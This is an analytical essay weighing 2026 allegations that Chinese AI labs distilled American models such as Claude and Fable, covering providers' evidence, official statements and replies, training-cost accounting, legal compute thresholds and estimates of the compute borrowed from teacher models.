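Kratsios made a more precise claim in July. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large model with public weights, on 16 July. Within a week, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Fable is Anthropic's strongest generally available model. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. If he is right about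 the chips, less of K3's performance needs to be explained by distillation.

The public evidence on Fable is thin. Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on 12 June, and that Anthropic then disabled access to them worldwide. K3 came out only 34 days later, so Moonshot had little time to collect Fable's outputs and train on them, and even less if the shutdown lasted. Anthropic, the company best placed to confirm Kratsios's claim, did not do so in its September report. Anthropic says there that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and Zhipu is the only laboratory it describes trying Fable. Its account of Moonshot mentions Opus, a different Claude model. The report covers selected cases, so it doesn't refute Kratsios.

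OpenAI did not confirm that Moonshot had distilled its models either. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that week that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on their outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

The joint advisory of 8 September, from the NSA, CISA and FBI, is the government's most detailed statement. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China), and the agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the charges against each company. Alibaba allegedly distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 for its Qwen models. StepFun allegedly took reasoning and coding ability over the following months,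 and Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Fable 5. For DeepSeek, the article lists four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok 4 as used to train R1 and "R3", probably a slip for V3. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, six months after R1, so its outputs cannot have been used to train the original R1, though they could have been used for a later update of V3. The list is hard to assess because it does not match each American model to the DeepSeek model it allegedly helped train.

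### Anthropic's September report

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes distillation cases involving seven Chinese laboratories. It gives counts for five, which add up to about 190 million exchanges.

The new charges differ in kind as well as size. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and kept exchanges for training. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude to make training data, without showing the users Claude's answers. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from services that log users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax allegedly ran its own reselling service through a shell company. Anthropic gives no count for SenseTime or MiniMax, and infers MiniMax's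 purpose from the service offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Target | Scale claimed | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Unnamed companies and researchers | Gemini | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign | One quoted instruction |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Claude | Over 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges | Outline of attribution methods, one approximate prompt |
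| 23 April | White House | Entities mainly in China | American frontier models | Tens of thousands of proxy accounts | Assertion |
| 10 June | Anthropic, in its letter | Alibaba | Claude | Over 28.8 million exchanges, almost 25,000 accounts | Dates and totals |
| July | Kratsios | Moonshot | Fable | None given | Assertion |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Billions of tokens, millions of exchanges | Lists of target models and routes |
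| 10 September | Anthropic | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi; SenseTime and MiniMax without counts | Claude, mainly Opus | Over 151 million, 23 million, 12.1 million, 3.4 million and 400,000 exchanges | Case descriptions |

The September counts cover different periods, so ranking the companies by total is misleading. Alibaba's and Moonshot's counts run from May to July, but DeepSeek's covers 14 days in July. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's daily rate.

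### How a provider traces traffic to a laboratory

Activity on a single account is rarely enough to identify a campaign. The June letter's figures of 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days and 25,000 accounts average about 26 per account per day, which is what a busy programmer might send. In one ten-day stretch, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. Its example is a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless once but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive through hundreds of accounts.

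The provider can then group the accounts by what they share. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic cites identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading one workload over many accounts. Payment and network records are good evidence of a common operator, but the operator may be a reseller with many customers. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. In September, Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

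Anthropic therefore needs evidence in the requests that points to the laboratory. It says that request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, let it trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is the strongest evidence it describes, because a reseller's ordinary customers would have no reason to leave such traces. But Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts left them. If only a few did, and Anthropic linked the rest to them through shared payments or timing, Moonshot would almost certainly be responsible for some of the traffic, but the total of 3.4 million would depend on how well Anthropic had grouped the accounts.

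Timing is weaker evidence than a leak of employee details. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, but many ordinary customers also move quickly to a better model. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of distilling laboratories and 60% of resellers serving programmers would switch within a day. Seeing the switch would then multiply the odds that the customer is a laboratory by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If 30% of laboratory campaigns leaked a senior employee's details and only one reseller in a thousand did, seeing such a leak would multiply the odds by 300. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with MiniMax's public product plans. A close match would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic publishes neither set of dates.

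The September cases add evidence from the content of the requests. If DeepSeek's customers were talking to Claude, Anthropic's logs would contain conversations from people who thought they were using DeepSeek. Some laboratories also allegedly used Claude for programming. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and launch and monitor training runs. Such logs would be unusually good evidence that a laboratory trained on Claude's outputs, but Anthropic has not published them.

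### What outsiders cannot check

In the same September report, Anthropic lists domain names and a network address for a dating-app fraud, which other companies can look up in their own records, but it lists none for the distillation campaigns. It may have good reasons, since resellers could use the details to avoid detection, and it says it shares technical indicators privately with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Still, the public can check the fraud case more easily than the accusation against Alibaba.

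The totals also mix different uses, so they don't measure how much of Claude's output a laboratory trained on. Moonshot's 23 million may include requests that it relayed to serve its customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of what it relayed. Zhipu used most of the roughly 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it over ten days in June to clean outputs collected earlier. One unnamed laboratory sent over twelve thousand requests just to test ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, and most of them failed.

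The two Alibaba counts also overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. At the June letter's average of 640,000 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have sent about 23 million between 1 May and 5 June. That leaves about 128 million of the later count for the next eight weeks, or 2.3 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic after Anthropic wrote to the Senate, or Anthropic later attributed more of the spring traffic to Alibaba. Revising an attribution is normal in security work, but a revision that large would show how much the totals depend on the provider's methods.

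*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, describes the February and June figures as "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts". The government's statements don't clearly provide that verification. Anthropic passes its findings to the authorities, so part of the advisory may rest on the same logs. The advisory also names StepFun, which Anthropic has not accused. This suggests that the agencies had other sources too, but the two press accounts don't show which source supports which charge.

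Anthropic has a stake in the outcome. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on a leading coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that ranks models, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from a finding that K3 owes its quality to Claude. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and in its February post it argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. It claims there that the Chinese laboratories' advances "depend in significant part" on American models, which logs of exchanges cannot establish. However, the company had to admit that thousands of fraudulent accounts got past its checks and that its defences failed to stop some extraction of hidden reasoning. Making up figures about a company as large as Alibaba in a letter to senators would also be a serious risk. Anthropic's interests give more reason to doubt its account of what the laboratories gained than its claim that the traffic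 existed.

### The Reuters documents

Reuters collected evidence that doesn't depend on any provider's logs. For a report of 17 November, carried by The Straits Times, it reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It found that Chinese use of American models' outputs had spread from research into industry, where companies were writing software to automate the process and employing specialists to prepare the material.

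The Shanghai Jiao Tong University paper that used o1's answers is one example. Alibaba researchers described a more systematic method in April 2025. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained smaller Qwen models on the results. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using plans written by GPT-4o to train a smaller model to organise teams of AI agents working on programming problems. None of the three institutions responded to Reuters.

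These papers are better evidence of training than anything Anthropic has published, because the researchers describe their own work. The distillation they describe is much more modest, though. The Shanghai training set was tiny beside the millions of exchanges that Anthropic counts, and researchers running a covert campaign would be unlikely to publish it. All three papers involve OpenAI's models, so Alibaba's paper doesn't confirm that Alibaba distilled Claude. But it makes the charge easier to believe, because it shows that people at the company knew how to turn a rival's answers into Qwen training data and thought it worth doing.

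The government documents are relevant to the agencies' phrase about awareness. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation, for example in a January policy package on AI in manufacturing, but found no instruction to distil American models. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs. If that is accurate, at least some developers think the two are different.

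### The replies

China's commerce ministry gave the first direct government answer to the Moonshot charge on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), translated by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the spokesperson says that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing" and amount to a double standard. The spokesperson attacks the evidence but does not say that Moonshot never used Claude, so the statement is narrower than the translators' reading of it as a flat rejection of the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models.

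The ministry also argues that Chinese models have appeared too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This is a reasonable point against the claim about Fable and K3, given the 34-day gap. It is weaker against the broader charge, because developers can add distilled examples in post-training, and the accusers say Moonshot had been drawing on earlier Claude models for a year.

The ministry's charge of a double standard is partly fair. It says many American companies have distilled Chinese models, though it names none. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over the material they trained on. However, the American charge is mainly about using false identities to reach models whose owners forbid it, which is different from using a model whose owner has published the weights under a permissive licence. The ministry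 doesn't address the use of false identities.

After the September advisory, the ministry again called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted on the allegations, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li also object that the advisory provided no evidence. The advisory does contain specific allegations, but the press accounts report no records that an outsider could test.

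The companies have said less than the ministry. None of the six replied to The Next Web about the advisory, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June or September. The best case for Moonshot's engineering has come from outside the company. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. But Arena's leaderboard measures how good K3 is, and a model could be good because of its developer's own training work or because it was distilled from a rival.

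### Four grades of evidence

It helps to grade each claim by who can confirm it, and to grade the claim about access separately from the claim about training.

The lowest grade is a provider's assertion about its own logs. It covers all the counts in the table, including Google's and the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba. Kratsios's claim about Fable also belongs here, because the government has not said where its information came from. Assertions at this grade can still be credible. Anthropic's claim that people at DeepSeek and Moonshot used Claude through disguised accounts is specific, and it is consistent with OpenAI's separate account of DeepSeek staff using disguised routes. Anthropic's totals deserve less confidence, and its claims about how much the laboratories gained deserve even less.

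The next grade requires a second provider to find the same operators in its own records. Anthropic says that industry partners corroborated its February attributions "in some cases", but doesn't identify the partners or the cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused DeepSeek of disguised access, which comes close, but neither has said publicly that the same accounts or people appear in both companies' logs. Brockman declined to go that far about Moonshot. The advisory would reach this grade if the agencies showed that several providers had separately traced the traffic to the same company.

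The accused company's own documents are even stronger evidence, since they can show what happened after the outputs left the provider. Alibaba's 2025 paper provides this stronger evidence that its researchers trained Qwen models on outputs from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it provides no evidence about the number of exchanges with Claude a year later.

An admission is the strongest grade of evidence, but only for what the company admits. DeepSeek has acknowledged only that its web data contained answers written by OpenAI models, and no company has admitted to running a covert campaign.

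The relay allegations could move up the scale without an admission. Anthropic says that the requests DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded included internal documents from a Chinese technology company and working credentials from several others. Those companies know what they sent and when, so Anthropic could show them, or an auditor they trust, the matching requests in its logs.

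## Reading a stated training cost or compute figure

A low training cost is a reason to suspect distillation only if the figure covers the same work as the figures for other models. Most published figures cover only one part of making a model.

### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which is an estimate of what the chip time would have cost to rent. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, a slower Nvidia model made for the Chinese market. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text V3 can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

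The price is the less certain of the two inputs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, assume that an H800 hour costs between $1.50 and $3.00. At those prices, the same run would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

The hours are easier to check, because the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on determine roughly how many FLOP it needs. Denain and Wu convert FLOP to money with

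$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times u \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

where $u$ is the share of the chip's peak speed that training achieves in practice. They assume 15% to 35% for pre-training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's published design that the training needed $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Spread over DeepSeek's own hours, that many FLOP would mean V3 ran its chips at about 19% of their peak for the low-precision arithmetic it used, which is within the normal range.

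The same estimate nearly matches DeepSeek's count of chip-hours but puts the cost at only $2.9 million, a little over half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumes a lower price per chip-hour than DeepSeek's $2. The close match in hours makes DeepSeek's count believable for the run it describes, but it doesn't reveal any other runs or show where the training text came from.

DeepSeek states in its report that the costs cover only the "official training" of V3 and exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see how much it matters. The cost table also has no line for staff or for acquiring data.

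V3's stated cost also appears to leave out the training of its teacher model, even though DeepSeek owned both models. DeepSeek says that during post-training it distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a model in its own R1 series. The 5,000 GPU hours of post-training are far too few to include training a full-size teacher of that kind, since DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero alone took 101,000.

### The separate bill for R1

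The $5.6 million figure is for V3, but it is easy to attach to R1, whose release caused the alarm of January 2025. DeepSeek later reported a separate cost of $294,000 for R1 in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, based on 147,000 H800 hours, again at $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 itself took 41,000, and creating the supervised fine-tuning data took 5,000.

R1's figure excludes the pre-training of V3-Base, the model DeepSeek started from. Adding V3's total gives about 2.9 million hours and $5.9 million for the official runs behind both models. The R1 table also omits DeepSeek's earlier trials on older A100 chips, which used a smaller model with 30 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model's weights).

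The $10,000 line is small, but it matters for distillation. According to DeepSeek, its own models wrote most of R1's roughly 4.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, so the table includes the chip time for writing them. If DeepSeek had obtained the same text through a rival's API, the table would have included neither those hours nor the API fees, because it counts only DeepSeek's chip-hours. This method makes a developer that takes its data from someone else look more efficient than one that generates its own.

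Other developers' figures have similar gaps. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, tabulates published figures that cover very different stages. MiniMax's figure for its M1 model covers three weeks of reinforcement learning. The figure for Llama-SEA-LION, a model for South-East Asian languages, covers further training of Meta's Llama but not Meta's original development of it.

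| Model | Stated figure | What the figure covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million H800 hours, $5.576 million | Pre-training, context extension, post-training | Earlier trials, the R1-series teacher, cost of acquiring data |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 H800 hours, $294,000 | R1-Zero, fine-tuning data, R1 | V3-Base, trials on the smaller model |
| MiniMax-M1 | About 258,000 H800 hours, $0.53 million | Reinforcement learning | The base model and 7.5 trillion tokens of further pre-training |
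| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B | 12,800 H200 hours and 63,360 H100 hours | Further pre-training and instruction tuning | Meta's training of Llama |
| Olmo 3 32B | About $2.75 million at $2 an H100 hour | Applying the final recipe | Research that could have lengthened the project |

The Allen Institute's researchers object in *Olmo 3* (2025) to reducing a model's cost to a single dollar figure, and they also report how long each stage took. They ran several post-training experiments to find settings that worked, and one stage that needed 18 hours of computing took several days because the cluster was unstable. Their $2.75 million figure corresponds to about 1.4 million H100 hours. Generating the institute's synthetic data took millions of GPU hours, which may equal or exceed that total, though the chips may not be comparable.

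### The advisory's objection

The NSA, CISA and FBI object that the $5.6 million figure omits "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation", as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Critics are right that DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of any data taken from OpenAI, but DeepSeek never said the figure covered data at all. It would be the same if the company had written every training example itself, bought them all from a supplier or taken them from OpenAI. So the omission is not a sign of concealment, and the same objection applies to nearly every training cost that any developer has published. DeepSeek did cause some of the confusion by calling the sum "our total training costs", which many readers took to mean the cost of developing the model.

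The dates also limit how much the objection can explain. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as V3-Base's knowledge cutoff and released V3 that December. SecureWorld dates the alleged campaign from late 2024. If that is right, the campaign's outputs probably came too late for most of V3's pre-training and could have entered mainly in post-training, which took 5,000 hours. Of the teacher models SecureWorld lists for DeepSeek, only some GPT-4 variants were available in time. The others, such as Grok 4, could have helped only later versions of V3, which the $5.6 million doesn't cover.

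A small amount of post-training data can still matter a great deal, so the dates don't disprove the accusation against DeepSeek. But they show that the advisory combines the training cost of one version of V3 with a list of teacher models that mostly applies to its successors.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also don't explain what "true cost" means. It could be the price DeepSeek paid for the outputs, the compute used to generate them, or the compute DeepSeek avoided using, and these could differ by large factors. The agencies say that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. If so, the amount paid would be a poor guide to the compute used. SecureWorld points out that the agencies offer no cost accounting of their own, so the size of the missing cost has to be estimated from token counts and the cost of running the teacher model.

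### The final run and everything before it

Even a complete account of V3's training run would cover only the last step in developing it. Before a developer starts a final run, it tries ideas at smaller scale, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate the share of a company's research and development compute used for the final runs of its released models.

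Denain and Wu could do this for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. They took the research compute figures from the companies' filings. For the final runs, they used the formula above to convert Epoch's estimates of each model's training FLOP into dollars, and matched each spending period to models released about a quarter later.

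| Company | Spending period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three companies spent most of their spending totals on things other than the final runs. If V3's $5.6 million had been between 9.6% and 22.6% of the related research spending, that spending would have been between $25 million and $58 million. This is an illustration, not an estimate for DeepSeek, which is not in the sample. The shares are also company-wide, so a laboratory with one cheap model and several expensive failures would have a very different ratio for that model.

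Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* argues that comparing DeepSeek's chip-time cost with what US companies invest in chips and data centres is neither fair nor direct. OpenAI's $5 billion research budget is about 900 times the $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run, but most of that gap comes from comparing one run with a whole budget. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs in 2024, for more than one model, so the like-for-like ratio is at most about 90 to 1. That is still a large gap, and it could reflect cheaper methods, a smaller model, distillation or some mixture of them.

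### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company that follows the leaders should be able to skip many failed experiments, because it can read papers, hear which ideas worked, study the leaders' models or train on their outputs. Denain and Wu reason that it should therefore spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs.

Distillation should raise the final run's share of the follower's spending. Generating synthetic data is counted as research spending outside the final run, so if a rival's chips generate the data, some of that spending doesn't appear on the follower's books.

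MiniMax's 22.6% fits the prediction, and Denain and Wu note that it is consistent with Anthropic's allegations against the company. However, much of MiniMax's estimated final-run spending went on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose cost Epoch estimates only roughly, at $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), which is close to OpenAI's. The alleged campaign targeted coding, so a high share that depends on a video model is poor evidence of the campaign's effect.

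Denain and Wu warn that their 12.2% estimate is too low, because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but couldn't remove the research behind Hailuo from the denominator. The correct figure without video is probably higher, though nobody outside MiniMax can tell by how much.

Z.ai doesn't fit the prediction. Its 12.3% share is close to OpenAI's, and the real share may be lower because its filing includes only fees to outside computing services, not the hardware it owns. Z.ai is also one of the companies accused of distillation. The filings don't show whether the borrowed outputs saved it little experimentation in that period, it spent the savings on other experiments, or it began distilling heavily only later.

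The conversion is also uncertain. For reinforcement learning, the main text of Epoch's analysis assumes that chips achieve 5% to 20% of their peak speed, while its appendix gives 1% to 10%. Halving the assumed speed doubles the estimated cost of that stage. Chips also tend to work less efficiently in experiments than in final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and I agree. Final runs are clearly a minority of the spending at all three companies, but the differences between the companies are too uncertain to show whether any of them distilled.

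### What legal thresholds count

Governments also use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, so how they count a teacher model's compute has legal consequences. By the estimate above, V3's $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is less than a third of the European Union's main threshold and about 3% of California's.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes synthetic data generation in that total, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. It doesn't specify whose chips must generate the data. Read literally, it could cover data generated on another company's chips, since the student's developer uses the outputs to improve its model. I see no comparable basis for counting the compute used to create the teacher. A model as large as V3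 would exceed the threshold only if generating its data took another $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than twice the compute of its own training run.

The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explain how to apply the AI Act but are not binding. As a rule of thumb, a developer that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if its changes use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Distillation leaves the teacher unmodified, so this test doesn't apply to it. Anyone applying the $10^{25}$ threshold can check the guidelines' annex on counting compute for how it treats data from outside suppliers.

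California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its compute threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, so on a plain reading, the student's total excludes both the compute used to train the teacher and the compute the provider used to generate the teacher's outputs.

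New York's legislature took a different approach in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. Besides models above $10^{26}$ operations that cost more than $100 million in compute, the bill covered any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The bill didn't add the teacher's compute to the student's, but a student of a large enough teacher could be covered with far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations of its own. A run the size of V3's would have narrowly exceeded the $5 million threshold. New York later amended the law to bring it closer to California's, and the current definition may no longer include the distillation clause.

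### What to ask of a stated figure

- Which version of the model does the figure describe, and when did the run end? A later update may have used different data and teachers.
- Is the figure in dollars, chip-hours or FLOP? For dollars, ask for the chip type and the assumed hourly price, then redo the sum at half and at double that price.
- Which stages does it include? Look for separate lines for pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
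- Did the developer start from existing weights, its own or another company's? If so, find the cost of the starting model and keep it as a separate line.
- Who wrote the synthetic training data, and on whose chips? The useful answer gives the teacher's name and all the tokens it generated, including those the developer threw away.
- Does it include failed runs and small trials? If not, it is a floor for the cost of developing the model.
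- Does the figure it is being compared with cover the same stages?
- For a legal threshold, which text applies on the relevant date, and does it count generation by an outside company?
- Who would face consequences if the figure were wrong? A company's directors answer to regulators for the spending in a stock-market filing. A developer that publishes its own technical report, or a rival that accuses it, usually runs much less risk.

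## Estimating the compute borrowed from the teacher

The NSA, CISA and FBI find a cost missing from DeepSeek's $5.6 million. Estimating it requires choosing a definition of "borrowed compute", which can mean the compute used to write the teacher's outputs (outsourced generation compute), the compute used to train the teacher, or the compute the student's developer saved (avoided compute).

Providers' counts of exchanges are enough for a rough estimate of outsourced generation compute. Avoided compute is harder to estimate because it depends on a comparison with a model that nobody trained. The student's total shouldn't include the teacher's training compute, although including it gives the largest totals.

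### Leaving out the teacher's own training

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with little compute can stay competitive, estimates that training R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and gives a "speculative guesstimate" of $4 \times 10^{25}$ for OpenAI's o1. If R1 learned from o1's outputs, which DeepSeek denies, adding the two figures would give R1 a total of $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, eleven times the compute used in its own training. This total can't measure how much DeepSeek took, because it would be the same whether DeepSeek had collected one answer from o1 or a billion.

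Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's also counts the same work repeatedly. OpenAI trained o1 once. If ten companies distilled it and each added $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to its own total, the ten totals together would include $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP that no chip ever performed. A law firm that uses o1 to summarise contracts draws on the model in the same way as a distiller, and nobody would add o1's training to the firm's computing budget. Distilling o1 also doesn't make it any less capable. OpenAI may lose customers to the student, but FLOP don't measure commercial losses.

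One way to estimate the borrowed compute is to assign each customer a share of the teacher's training compute in proportion to the tokens it bought. As an invented example, suppose the teacher took $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train and generates a quadrillion tokens for all its customers before its owner retires it. Each token then accounts for $4 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP of training, and a distiller that collects 400 billion tokens accounts for $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 0.04% of the total. This method divides the training compute fairly among customers, but it is a poor guide to what the student learned, because a few billion well-chosen tokens can teach more than a trillion ordinary ones.

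The student's benefit from the teacher's training belongs under avoided compute, which Epoch AI guesses could amount to a several-fold saving.

### From exchanges to FLOP

Outsourced generation compute is a product of four numbers:

$$C = E \times t \times 2 \times P$$

Here $E$ is the number of exchanges, $t$ is the number of tokens per exchange, and $P$ is the number of active parameters, the weights the teacher uses for each token. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per active parameter per token.

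Only $E$ comes from a provider. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. For $t$, Lambert suggests 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in his Interconnects essay, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the two companies together, most of them MiniMax's. He introduces the range with "estimates will vary", and I know of no public measurement behind it. The range looks high for plain questions and answers, since the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 average 5,355 tokens, but more plausible for long programming tasks, which Anthropic says were MiniMax's target.

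I assume the teacher, Claude, has 100 to 500 billion active parameters, because Anthropic doesn't publish its size. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights on any one token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. If Claude were as sparse as V3, my range would be too high and the borrowed compute would be smaller.

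At the low end, 150 billion tokens from a teacher with 100 billion active parameters take

$$1.5 \times 10^{11} \times 2 \times 10^{11} = 3 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

At the high end, 400 billion tokens from a teacher with 500 billion active parameters take $4 \times 10^{23}$.

V3's pre-training is a convenient yardstick because DeepSeek published the numbers. Training on a token costs about 6 FLOP per active parameter, 2 to run the model forward and 4 to work out how to change each weight. DeepSeek's report confirms both of the other inputs, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took

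$$6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The outputs that Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly took would then have cost Anthropic's chips between 1% and 12% of the FLOP in V3's pre-training.

The estimate of V3's training compute, used here for comparison, is fairly solid. V3's published design gives $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports 250 billion FLOP per training token, where the rule of 6 gives 222 billion. Using the reported figure would raise the total to $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. This difference of about a quarter matters little compared with the thirteenfold range in the estimates of borrowed compute.

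The rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter is less certain. Epoch AI notes in its analysis of R1's training that V3's unusual attention mechanism, the part of the model that looks back over earlier text, does as much arithmetic as everything else once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens. This doubles the total to 4 FLOP per active parameter. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, this happens only at around 50,000 tokens. Nobody outside Anthropic knows where Claude falls, and doubling the high end of the estimate would raise the share to about 24%.

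In January 2025, Epoch AI used the same rules to estimate that R1 had cost about $1 million on top of V3. DeepSeek later reported $294,000. Epoch AI had said that its biggest source of uncertainty was its guess at how many attempts R1-Zero made at each training step. I expect similar accuracy here, with the arithmetic roughly right and the guessed inputs off by a factor of three or more.

### What the percentage leaves out

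The student's developer also has to train on the text. Training a student the size of V3 once on all 150 to 400 billion tokens would take $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ to $8.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP on the developer's own chips. That is slightly more than the provider used to generate the text if the teacher is at the small end of my range, but if the teacher is at the large end, the provider supplies over 80% of the combined compute.

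The borrowed share also depends on what it is compared with. R1's training on top of V3-Base took 147,000 chip-hours, which would be $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP at the rate V3's pre-training achieved, about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per chip-hour. The borrowed compute would be between 17% and 220% of that. The true percentages are probably higher, since chips usually achieve less in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. The borrowed amount looks tiny next to all of a company's research compute, because final training runs made up only 10% to 23% of research compute at the companies Epoch AI studied. I think post-training is the fairer comparison for these campaigns, because most of the text would have been used there.

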